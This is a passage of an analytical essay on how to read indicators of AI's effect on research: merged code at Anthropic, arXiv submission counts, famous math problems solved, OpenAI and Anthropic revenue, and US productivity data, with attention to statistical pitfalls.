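Faulty code can raise the volume figures. If a developer merges a bad change, reverses it and then merges a corrected version, GitHub records three merged changes for one improvement. Jay Parikh, a vice president at GitHub's owner Microsoft, says that "completed work, not more code, is the output that matters," according to EconoTimes. To account for faulty code, an analyst should track the share of changes that developers reverse or repair within a few weeks. The analyst should also check what caused the reversals, because The Pragmatic Engineer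 reports that in April 2026 a GitHub bug undid merged changes for reasons unrelated to the quality of the code.

### What eight times more code is worth

Data from a single company avoid some of these problems because the company can keep its definitions fixed. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculated what this implies for researcher uplift. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

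Growth had recently slowed, even though the eightfold figure looks like part of a hockey stick. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second, so the doubling time lengthened from 2.5 months to 6.5. Three quarters are too few to establish a trend, but they don't support the idea that growth is still accelerating.

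Kwa's starting point is that coding is only part of research. Let M be the increase in code and β the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. In the simplest standard model, called Cobb-Douglas, and with no speed-up in other work, the uplift U is

U = M^β.

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa describes half as a rough median of what people he asked find reasonable. A share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3.

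It also depends, in principle, on how well extra code can substitute for other work such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 the two kinds of work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At high values, one can largely replace the other. If g is the speed-up per hour of coding, Kwa's more general model gives

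U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

Nobody observes g directly, but M is known, so one can solve for g and U at each value of σ.

| Substitution σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

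The uplift barely changes because researchers adjust how they spend their time. If code can't easily replace other work, they spend less time coding, so producing eight times as much code takes an enormous speed-up per hour. A much smaller speed-up is enough if code can easily replace other work, because they then spend almost all their time coding. The eightfold increase rules out σ = 0, where code output could at most double however fast coding became.

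This stability is partly luck. Kwa shows that the effect of σ nearly cancels when M is close to e², or 7.4. If code output rose 20-fold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 at σ = 0.5 and 6.0 at σ = 2. The larger the increase in code, the less one can infer from it alone about the increase in research.

A bigger problem is that the model treats a new line of code as equal to an old one. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, more than code on which an expensive experiment depends. When Kwa allowed for this, his estimate fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57.

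AI also writes code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing a project's task dependencies and a complete rework of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. Suppose half of the remaining code is of this kind and has almost no value. The simplest model then gives the results below. The last column uses Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that overall research progress rises with uplift to the power 0.55.

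| Code counted | Increase in code | Researcher uplift | Speed-up of research overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| After correcting for longer code | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| After also removing half as nearly worthless | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

An eightfold increase in code could therefore mean that research overall moves only 20% faster. The values in the last column are lower than the uplift because research also needs computing power, which extra code does not supply.

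Kwa thinks the corrections are smaller than this and puts the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5. He argues that longer code can't explain the rise from 2.5 to 8 times the old level, since AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when that rise began. This is a fair point about length, but it doesn't show how much of the added code was useful. The model also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that best advances research, though some may code more because AI has made it fun. On the other hand, his calculation leaves out any help with work other than coding, and a speed-up of 1.3 there would raise the simplest estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

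Anthropic could reduce much of this uncertainty with data it already has. For example, it could measure how much shorter its AI-written code becomes when someone removes the unnecessary lines, and record how its researchers now divide their time.

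## Judging paper counts and solved problems

Researchers now submit twice as many papers as two years ago to arXiv, the largest website for new scientific papers. The previous doubling took more than seven years. The number of famous mathematical problems solved has risen far more abruptly, from at most four a year to 32 in six months. The solved problems are better evidence that research has sped up, because mathematicians had named them before anyone solved them, whereas authors decide how much work goes into a paper.

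### arXiv submissions since 2016

arXiv hosts preprints, which are papers that researchers share before, or instead of, publishing them in a journal. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives its submissions for three Septembers.

| Month | Submissions | Growth per year since the previous row | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 9.6% | 7.6 years |
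| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% | 2.1 years |

At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026. The actual count was 63% higher. September 2026 had one more weekday than September 2024, but adjusting for this lowers recent growth only from 40% to 37% a year. Submissions set another record in October, at 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

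The large break therefore came after September 2024, at least 22 months after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The eight-year average could hide a smaller break after 2022. For example, growth of 8% a year until September 2022 and nearly 15% a year for the next two years would have produced the same count in 2024.

These figures also can't show whether there was another break in 2026. They fit growth of 40% in each of the last two years, but also growth of 14% in the first year and 72% in the second. Some fields grew slowly at first. telescoper (2026) quotes figures showing that astrophysics papers rose 14% in 2025, from 16,333 to 18,660. paulgp found that annual growth in economics papers rose only from 14% in 2022–2024 to 19% in 2024–2026. If those fields are typical, most of the overall increase came late. But faster growth in computing could also explain the overall increase.

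arXiv's statistics page, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), offers the count for every month since August 1991 as a download, so anyone can run the break tests on the full series. The safest comparison is between each month and the same month a year earlier, because submissions vary with the academic calendar.

### Two ways to get a false bend

A total can bend upward on a log plot even if every part of it grows at a steady rate. Suppose one category makes up 5% of submissions and grows 145% a year, while the rest grow 10% a year. The total grows 17% in the first year, 24% in the second and 38% in the third, because the fast category becomes a larger share of it.

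This matters for arXiv because its artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, but other categories also roughly doubled (闻乐, 2026). If cs.AI started at 5% of the total, the rest must have grown about 1.75-fold, or 32% a year. That is still more than three times the earlier rate for arXiv as a whole, so the speed-up extends well beyond AI research.

Gault (2026) attributes the sixfold rise to all of computer science, which is hard to reconcile with arXiv's total submissions. If computer science had made up a third of submissions in September 2024, a sixfold increase would have meant about 41,100 computer science submissions two years later, more than arXiv received in all fields combined.

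Sorting arXiv papers by the date of their last update creates a larger error. Authors can revise a paper at any time, and paulgp warns that this sorting produces a false recent surge. Suppose researchers post 1,000 new papers every year for ten years, and each year authors revise a random tenth of the papers from earlier years. Sorted by last update, the first year has 387 papers and the tenth has 1,900, so the count appears to grow about fivefold although the number of new papers is the same every year.

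The error would be especially large for 2026. In March, Fowlie (2026) described a sharp recent rise in revisions relative to new papers across all arXiv categories. An AI-generated analysis suggested that authors were using AI to revise their work, but Fowlie was sceptical.

### What language models did to output per author

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, estimated how much more researchers write after they start using AI. They studied 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities) from January 2018 to June 2024.

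To detect AI use, the researchers measured how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and measured the word frequencies again. They classified a later abstract as AI-assisted if its words matched the rewritten versions closely enough. They dated an author's AI use from the first such paper and compared each adopter's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI. They left out core AI fields, whose rapid growth could have distorted the result.

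Output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, ranging from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv. Gains for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries ranged from 23.7% to 46.2%. This pattern makes sense if AI mainly saves time on writing in English.

The comparison does not prove that AI caused the whole increase. Researchers who were about to become more productive may also have been more likely to try the tools. The method can date adoption only by a paper, so the "after" period begins when an author has just finished something. People who write many papers also have more chances to be flagged, while the detector misses authors who edit AI text heavily. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge these problems, though their result held under different detection methods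 and thresholds.

Even if the 36% gain is accurate, each author gets it only once, so it speeds up growth in total submissions only while more authors are adopting AI. If every arXiv author had started using AI after September 2024 and gained 36% over the old trend, there would have been about 33,700 submissions in September 2026, well below the actual 40,363. Many authors had already adopted AI by 2024, so new adoption would have added even less. The rest of the rise must have other causes, such as better tools, more authors or less work per paper.

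arXiv itself points to less work per paper. Gault quotes its complaint about more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several publications.

### Polish and quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether good writing still indicates good research. They measured the complexity of the writing with a standard readability formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. They judged research quality by whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

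Among papers without signs of AI, more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication, but among AI-assisted papers it was associated with a lower one. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal. These scores are a useful check because publication by June 2024 is a crude measure of quality, especially for papers only a few months old.

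The finding means that reviewers can no longer use polished prose as a sign of careful work, so they have to examine the research itself. It does not mean that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. The ICLR papers received about 28,000 reviews, or nearly four each. If submissions doubled, the conference would need another 28,000 reviews to keep the same number per paper.

A reference to a paper that does not exist is a more direct sign of carelessness. The Next Web describes a study in *The Lancet* that checked 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 2,828 had at least one invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The rate has risen tenfold but is still below 0.4%, so these papers make up only a tiny part of the growth in volume, though invented references are only one kind of poor work.

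### How moderation changes the count

arXiv has no full peer review, but volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic standards. It tightened its rules four times in a year.

| Date | New rule | Likely effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review and position papers in computer science must first pass peer review | A one-off drop in that field |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established one | Fewer first-time authors |
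| May 2026 | One-year ban for submitting low-quality AI text | Fewer careless papers |
| October 2026 | Two submissions a month per submitter | A limit on the most prolific submitters |

The Decoder reports that arXiv introduced the first rule after a surge in review articles, many of them AI-generated. MEXC says arXiv receives hundreds of these a month. That is only 1% or 2% of all submissions, so the rule could cause a visible step in a chart of computer science submissions but would barely change the arXiv total.

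Rejected papers seem to be missing from arXiv's long-run series. In March 2026, its statistics page listed 2,980,812 submissions. Adding the 2,431 articles from other archives gives 2,983,243, the number of articles available to read. Stricter moderation therefore lowers the count even if researchers send in as many papers as before. Since all four rules push the count down, they cannot explain its rise, and the number of papers researchers write has probably grown faster than the count.

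The October limit makes later counts harder to compare with earlier ones. According to 闻乐, it covers all categories together, and a rejected paper still counts toward the limit of two. But it applies only to the person who submits the paper, so telescoper expects large collaborations to avoid it by having different co-authors submit. arXiv announced the limit on the day it took effect, so a rush to submit beforehand is unlikely to have inflated September's count.

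October's record came despite the limit, but a 4% rise in one month is weak evidence about the trend, especially since October was also a record month in earlier years. If submissions level off in 2027, the new limit may be the reason, even if researchers are producing more than ever. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of published science to moderators' available time. Some researchers now get from a question to a result in days, and their additional papers may be real contributions.

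### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Counting solved problems from a list avoids much of this ambiguity, because splitting one solution into three papers doesn't raise the count. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for one year was four. The best known of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on 20 November with internal Claude models.

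AI does not seem to be good mainly at finding counterexamples. A counterexample disproves a general claim with a single case, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many possibilities. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found that 78 of the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October, or 21%, were counterexamples.

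### A Poisson test

If problems fall independently and at a steady rate, the number solved in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k solutions is

P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the average number for a period of that length. Adding up P(k) for 32 and above gives the chance of at least 32 solutions.

The total for 1992 to 2025 was less than 32, so those 34 years had at most 31 solutions, or an average of at most 0.46 per half-year. A more cautious test is to assume that the record pace of four a year was normal.

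| Assumed steady rate | Expected in six months | Chance of 32 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 1992–2025, at most | 0.46 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Earlier record year | 2 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ |

These probabilities are too small to take literally, because the solutions are not independent. One new model or method can solve several problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems shared a technique he had used himself.

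A steady rate is very hard to defend, even if the 32 solutions came from only six independent advances. At the average rate, the chance of six or more advances in a given half-year is about 1 in 120,000. The chance of that happening in at least one of the 68 half-years since 1992 is about 1 in 1,700. Even at the record pace, fewer than 2% of half-years would have six or more.

The recent pace is 16 times the old record, but we can't tell from a single six-month total whether the pace jumped once or is still accelerating.

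### Dates, attempts and partial solutions

Announcement dates can be badly misleading. Slashdot carried a report that on 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems, and the batch of 372 followed 66 days later. A curve through both batches would have a doubling time of about 13 days, but that figure depends on when OpenAI chose to publish and how many problems it chose to try.

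Results are also sometimes announced out of order. Quanta Magazine reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster found a proof about the 3D Euler equations, which describe fluid flow, a few days before Alpöge announced a result in geometry on 23 August. They announced the Euler proof after the geometry result. Gaps of a few days hardly affect a six-month total, but they can move a result from one month to the next.

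For older problems, the gap can be years. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and a website tracks which are still open. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier. According to Scientific American, AI helped move about 100 more to "solved" after October 2025, mostly by finding solutions in existing papers. A chart of these status changes would seem to show faster problem solving, but much of the increase came from faster literature searches.

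The number of solved problems can also rise because more were tried, even as the success rate falls. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results represent a success rate of 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. The newer problems may have been harder, so the lower rate does not show that the model got worse. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, so trying thousands of problems is now affordable, which is itself an important change.

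A count also needs a rule for partial solutions. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), which uses language models to rank problems by importance, classed 243 of its 500 entries as open with subcases solved. Counting those as solved would remove nearly half the list at once.

### Fame and a finite stock

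djbinder's ranking favours famous problems, which affects the comparison in two ways. AI companies have a commercial reason to work on them, so they may fall faster than obscure problems of equal difficulty. A solution also makes people write about a problem, so a ranking that includes papers from the past few months could promote problems because someone had just solved them. Counting only papers from before the wave would avoid this.

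A list made today can also leave out problems that were famous in 1995 but that nobody mentions now because they were solved long ago, which would make past progress look slower than it was. But if 32 per half-year had been normal since 1992, mathematicians would have solved about 2,200 problems of this rank, too many for such omissions to explain the change.

The list will also run out, much as a fixed set of test tasks becomes saturated. Suppose AI solves 32% of the remaining problems every half-year. Starting from 100 problems, it would solve 32, then 22, 15 and 10. The chart would show a steep decline even though AI was as good at solving open problems as before. The decline would be steeper if AI solved the easier problems first.

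The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) has warned that good open problems may become scarce because people and AI are using them up like a non-renewable resource. New problems are easy to invent, but mathematicians would learn nothing from most of them. Refilling the list with such problems would keep the count high but make it less meaningful.

### What each count says about research

Some mathematicians dispute that people wanted these problems solved. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." He replies that the group does not speak for the whole profession. He knows of no direct practical use for the results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the underlying ideas could do many new things with them. Mathematicians may object to OpenAI's methods, but they had asked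 many of these questions themselves, and some had spent years trying to answer them.

That makes solved problems a stronger measure than papers, just as software that people use is a stronger measure than lines of code. arXiv's count shows that researchers are producing papers much faster. Some of that work may be useful, but the count doesn't separate a discovery from a paper that adds little. The count of solved problems shows that the rate of discovery itself rose, though only in a field where a proof is either valid or not. It is weak evidence about biology or medicine, where an experiment may take years.

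The two counts can move in opposite directions. Under arXiv's new limit, one person would need more than 15 years to submit 372 papers.

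## Judging AI company revenue

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, and faster again in early 2026. Most of that acceleration came from adding the revenue of a fast-growing company to that of a slower-growing one, and growth has slowed since the summer.

A company earns revenue only when a customer pays, whereas researchers and programmers can raise their counts of papers and commits by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. For this reason Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark and "the hardest to game". A business that spends more on AI is probably getting more use from it. Published revenue figures can still mislead, because private companies choose how to calculate them and many of the figures come from leaks.

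### What annualised revenue means

Annualised revenue, or run rate, is what a company would earn in a year if sales continued at their recent pace. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, multiplies monthly subscription fees by 12, and adds the two. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026).

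The multiplication magnifies short-lived changes. An extra $100 million of usage in one 28-day period adds $1.3 billion to Anthropic's run rate, even if customers never repeat it. Anthropic warns investors that holidays can affect the figure.

Mixing run rates with full-year revenue in one chart can also create a false bend. If a company grows tenfold a year, its full-year revenue is only 39% of its December run rate. Plotting full-year revenue for the early years and a run rate for the latest one would raise the last point 2.6-fold.

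On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to go public, and the run rates it had announced can now be checked against its quarterly accounts. Four times its second-quarter revenue is $46 billion, close to its announced run rate of $47 billion in May (quoted in Willison, 2026). Four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, which is between the run rates of $65 billion at the end of July and about $71 billion at the end of September. The announced figures were therefore sound, at least for 2026.

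### The series since 2023

OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022 and reached an annualised $1 billion in 2023, after launching ChatGPT. The later figures below come mainly from You and Bye, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) and the reports by Ehsan and Forlini. Where a source gives only the total and Anthropic's share, OpenAI's figure is the difference.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined run rate | Combined growth per year since previous row |
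|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | | | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1-fold |
| August 2025 | $13 billion | $5 billion | $18 billion | 5.7-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion | 3.4-fold |
| End of March 2026 | $25 billion | $30 billion | $55 billion | 11-fold |
| Early August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion | 7-fold |
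| End of October 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion | 2.4-fold |

Todd's growth factors were 3.2 for 2024, 4.7 for 2025 and about 8 for early 2026, but the annualised factor for 2026 falls to 5.9 when measured from January to the end of October. If OpenAI stays at $50 billion and Anthropic grows by 0% to 14% a month in November and December, the total will end the year at $131 billion to $155 billion. That is 4.4 to 5.2 times its level at the start of the year, about the same growth as in 2025.

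Growth rates for single quarters are very uncertain. Epoch AI allows for an error of about 30% in reported revenues. Annualising a quarter's growth means raising the ratio of two revenue figures to the fourth power, so a 30% error in one of them changes the result almost threefold.

Other companies are harder to include. Google does not report Gemini revenue separately, though Todd thinks usage of the models has grown faster than OpenAI's but slower than Anthropic's. You and Bye found that every other company devoted to developing models, including Mistral and the Chinese laboratories, had a run rate below $1 billion when last reported, in late 2025 or 2026.

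### How two steady exponentials make a bend

Suppose two companies grow at constant but different rates, a and b. Their combined revenue is

N = A·e^(at) + B·e^(bt),

where A and B are their starting revenues. If w is the second company's share of the total, the total's growth rate is the weighted average

g = (1 − w)·a + w·b.

The faster company's share keeps rising, so the average moves toward its rate. Since the share changes at a speed of dw/dt = w·(1 − w)·(b − a), the growth rate changes at a speed of

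dg/dt = w·(1 − w)·(b − a)².

dg/dt is positive whenever the two companies' growth rates differ, so their total revenue bends upward on a log plot. The bend is sharpest when the companies have equal revenue. With more than two companies, dg/dt equals the variance of their growth rates, weighted by revenue, so the total still bends upward if the rates differ.

For example, suppose one company starts at 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold.

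| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of total | Faster company's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | | 9% |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1-fold | 22% |
| 2 | 123 | 100 | 223 | 4.9-fold | 45% |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4-fold | 70% |
| 4 | 1,501 | 10,000 | 11,501 | 8.0-fold | 87% |
| 5 | 5,252 | 100,000 | 105,252 | 9.2-fold | 95% |

The companies' combined revenue seems to accelerate every year, although neither company's own revenue does. Once the faster-growing company makes up most of the total, the total's growth rate levels off just below tenfold. An analyst who had fitted a super-exponential curve to the first three years would have expected the growth rate to keep rising.

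### Fitting each company separately

The remedy is to fit each company's revenue separately on a log plot and check whether either line bends. Epoch AI did this with data from the date each company first reported $1 billion, and found that Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI about 3.4-fold. Anthropic's share of their combined revenue was 15% at the start of 2025 and 30% at the start of 2026. At those constant growth rates, combined revenue would grow 4.4-fold in 2025 and 5.4-fold in 2026. It actually grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and is on track to grow 4.4- to 5.2-fold in 2026. Anthropic's rising share can therefore explain the yearly totals without any lasting acceleration at either company.

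OpenAI's revenue growth has slowed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* used BIC to choose the number of line segments and found growth of 13.8-fold a year from March to December 2023, then 3.2-fold a year until August 2025. At the second rate, OpenAI would have reached about $61 billion by the end of November 2026. Forlini reports roughly $50 billion, the same as two months earlier. The plateau followed a quarter for which The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported a rise of nearly 50%.

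Anthropic's revenue did accelerate for a time. The quarterly figures below come from its filings, as reported by Ehsan, Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* and Rijo's *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth per quarter | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.37 billion | | |
| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | 111% | 2.8 months |
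| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% | 3.7 months |
| January–March 2026 | $4.73 billion | 85% (two-quarter average) | 3.4 months |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% | 2.3 months |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% | 5.4 months |

This looks like a burst of growth rather than continuing acceleration. Over the 22 months to October 2026, Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $81 billion, or 11-fold a year. Steady tenfold annual growth would have reached the same level about a month later. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became useful enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 to attract a rush of new customers, as ChatGPT had done for OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI's growth slowed to about threefold the following year.

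Fitting each company's revenue separately can also mislead. If customers switch from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's revenue trend steepens even if total spending on AI doesn't rise, just as some of its benchmark gains may come from catching up with rivals. An analyst therefore needs to look at the companies' combined revenue as well.

In the spring, Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year once it had most of the revenue, or slow to OpenAI's rate. By the end of October it had 62% of the combined total, which would grow about 7.5-fold a year if both companies kept their earlier rates. The total has grown at an annualised rate of only 2.4-fold since early August, because Anthropic slowed sharply. But Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October, equivalent to almost fivefold a year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had expected growth to pick up in the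 fourth quarter. Three months of data are too little to tell which rate will last.

### Gross sales, net sales and resale

OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use Claude, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

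This difference in method produced a false jump in OpenAI's reported revenue this autumn. OpenAI's run rate was $40 billion in August, and in late September several outlets reported that it was close to $70 billion, an apparent rise of 75%. Mills later found that the larger figure had been calculated by Anthropic's method to help investors compare the companies. By OpenAI's usual method, the run rate was $50 billion, a rise of 25%. The choice of method also affects which company was ahead. By Anthropic's method, they were almost level at the end of September, with OpenAI at about $70 billion and Anthropic at about $71 billion.

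Even if a company counts revenue consistently, the choice between gross and net can change the trend when sales move between channels. Suppose customers' total spending doubles from 100 to 200, the share that goes through cloud providers rises from 20% to 60%, and the providers keep 30% of the sales they handle. Gross revenue doubles, but net revenue rises only from 94 to 164, or about 1.7-fold.

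Industry totals can count the same money more than once. If a customer pays $100 for a coding app and the app's maker pays Anthropic $60 for the model behind it, the two companies report $160 of revenue between them. The research firm Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, removed such duplicates and estimated the whole generative AI industry's revenue at about $175 billion a year in June 2026.

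Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and also sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest returns to them as cloud revenue. This makes their cloud revenue a poor measure of independent demand for AI. These investments do not directly raise Anthropic's own revenue, which would happen only if its investors also bought its products.

### Prices and computing capacity

Revenue is price times quantity, so a price cut can hide growth in usage. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that amount back would raise quarterly growth only from 47% to 52%, so price cuts explain little of the slowdown from 144%.

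A shortage of computing power may explain more. Todd noted in the spring that Anthropic's first-quarter growth, 81-fold when annualised, could not continue because there were too few chips to serve that many customers. The cost of renting chips had just risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, even though this cost significantly more than its long-term contracts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company would be unlikely to do that unless demand exceeded its existing capacity.

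When computing capacity limits sales, revenue depends on when data centres open as well as on how good the models are. Sales could jump when a new site opens or level off when one is delayed, regardless of whether the models are improving.

### Value that revenue leaves out

Customers usually get more from a product than they pay for it. Todd gives the example of an hour-long coding task that Claude can do for $0.30 and a person would do for $30. If the results are equally good, the customer keeps $29.70 of the value and only $0.30, or 1%, counts as revenue. If competition then cut the price to $0.03 and customers bought five times as much, revenue would halve while the work done rose fivefold. Subscription revenue also excludes the use of free versions and the AI that companies use in their own research.

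Revenue can also rise without better models. New technology takes years to spread, and You and Bye expect that sales would keep growing for a while even if progress stopped tomorrow.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Most forecasters expected too little revenue. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared what happened with several predictions, including one from superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The table adds two company forecasts. Anthropic gave one to investors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. The other is implied by Forlini's report that OpenAI was about 20% below its internal expectations.

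| Forecaster | Annualised revenue forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| *AI 2027* | $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 | $65 billion to $71 billion |
| Anthropic | Over $50 billion by the end of July 2026 | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | About $62 billion at the end of November 2026 | About $50 billion |
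| Todd | $225 billion for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 | About $131 billion for the two largest by the end of October |

The superforecasters' figure was three times the $30 billion at which the two companies began 2026, so it implied a return to 2024's growth rate. The shift in revenue toward the faster-growing company was enough to make that unlikely. If each company had kept its earlier growth rate, the total would have reached about $160 billion. Even *AI 2027* forecast too little revenue, since Anthropic passed $38 billion in the spring, about five months earlier than predicted.

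Todd's forecast required 7.5-fold growth in 2026, close to the annualised rate of the first months of the year. To reach $225 billion from October's level, the two companies would have to grow 31% a month in November and December. His forecast covered a slightly wider group of companies, and he says the outcome still falls within his range of uncertainty. OpenAI missed its target of about $62 billion, which was almost exactly what its old 3.2-fold trend implied, so its growth fell below a steady exponential.

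## Judging productivity statistics

If AI helps the businesses that pay for it, their output per hour should eventually grow faster. US output per hour has grown about one percentage point a year faster since 2023 than it did from 2005 to 2022. But much of the speedup has other causes, and the data cannot yet show that the trend has changed.

### Two kinds of productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), calculates it by dividing an index of inflation-adjusted output by an index of hours worked, including those of business owners and unpaid family workers.

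Total factor productivity (TFP) compares output with labour and capital together. Capital includes equipment, buildings and software. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the two measures are related by

growth of output per hour = growth of TFP + α · (growth of capital per hour),

where α is capital's share of income. If α is 0.4 and capital per hour grows 3% a year, labour productivity grows 1.2% a year even if nobody finds a better way to work. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) calls this capital deepening. An investment boom in chips and data centres can therefore raise labour productivity before AI makes anyone else's work more efficient.

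The business cycle also affects both measures. At the start of a recession, output usually falls before employers cut hours, as CME Group notes, so productivity drops temporarily. When demand recovers, the same staff and machines produce more and productivity jumps. The San Francisco Fed adjusts its TFP index for how intensively businesses use their workers and equipment, but the standard labour productivity figures are not adjusted for this.

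The first estimates are also provisional. The Bureau of Labor Statistics initially put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6% and later raised it to 4.9%. These are annualised rates, so the revision changed the estimated level of productivity by only about 0.3%, but it would make a chart of quarterly growth look very different.

Errors in counting hours can last longer. Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, warns that official employment data may leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If the share of hours missed rose by 0.5 percentage points over two years, measured productivity growth would be too high by about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

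### The latest US figures

*America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (International Business Times, 2026) cites San Francisco Fed averages for the business sector that show a partial recovery from a long period of slow productivity growth.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% |
| First quarter of 2023 to second quarter of 2026 | 2.5% |

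More investment and heavier use of labour and equipment contributed 1.3 points a year to the latest average, nearly double their earlier contribution. That rise accounts for about 0.6 points of the one-point increase, which leaves about 0.4 points for everything else, including AI.

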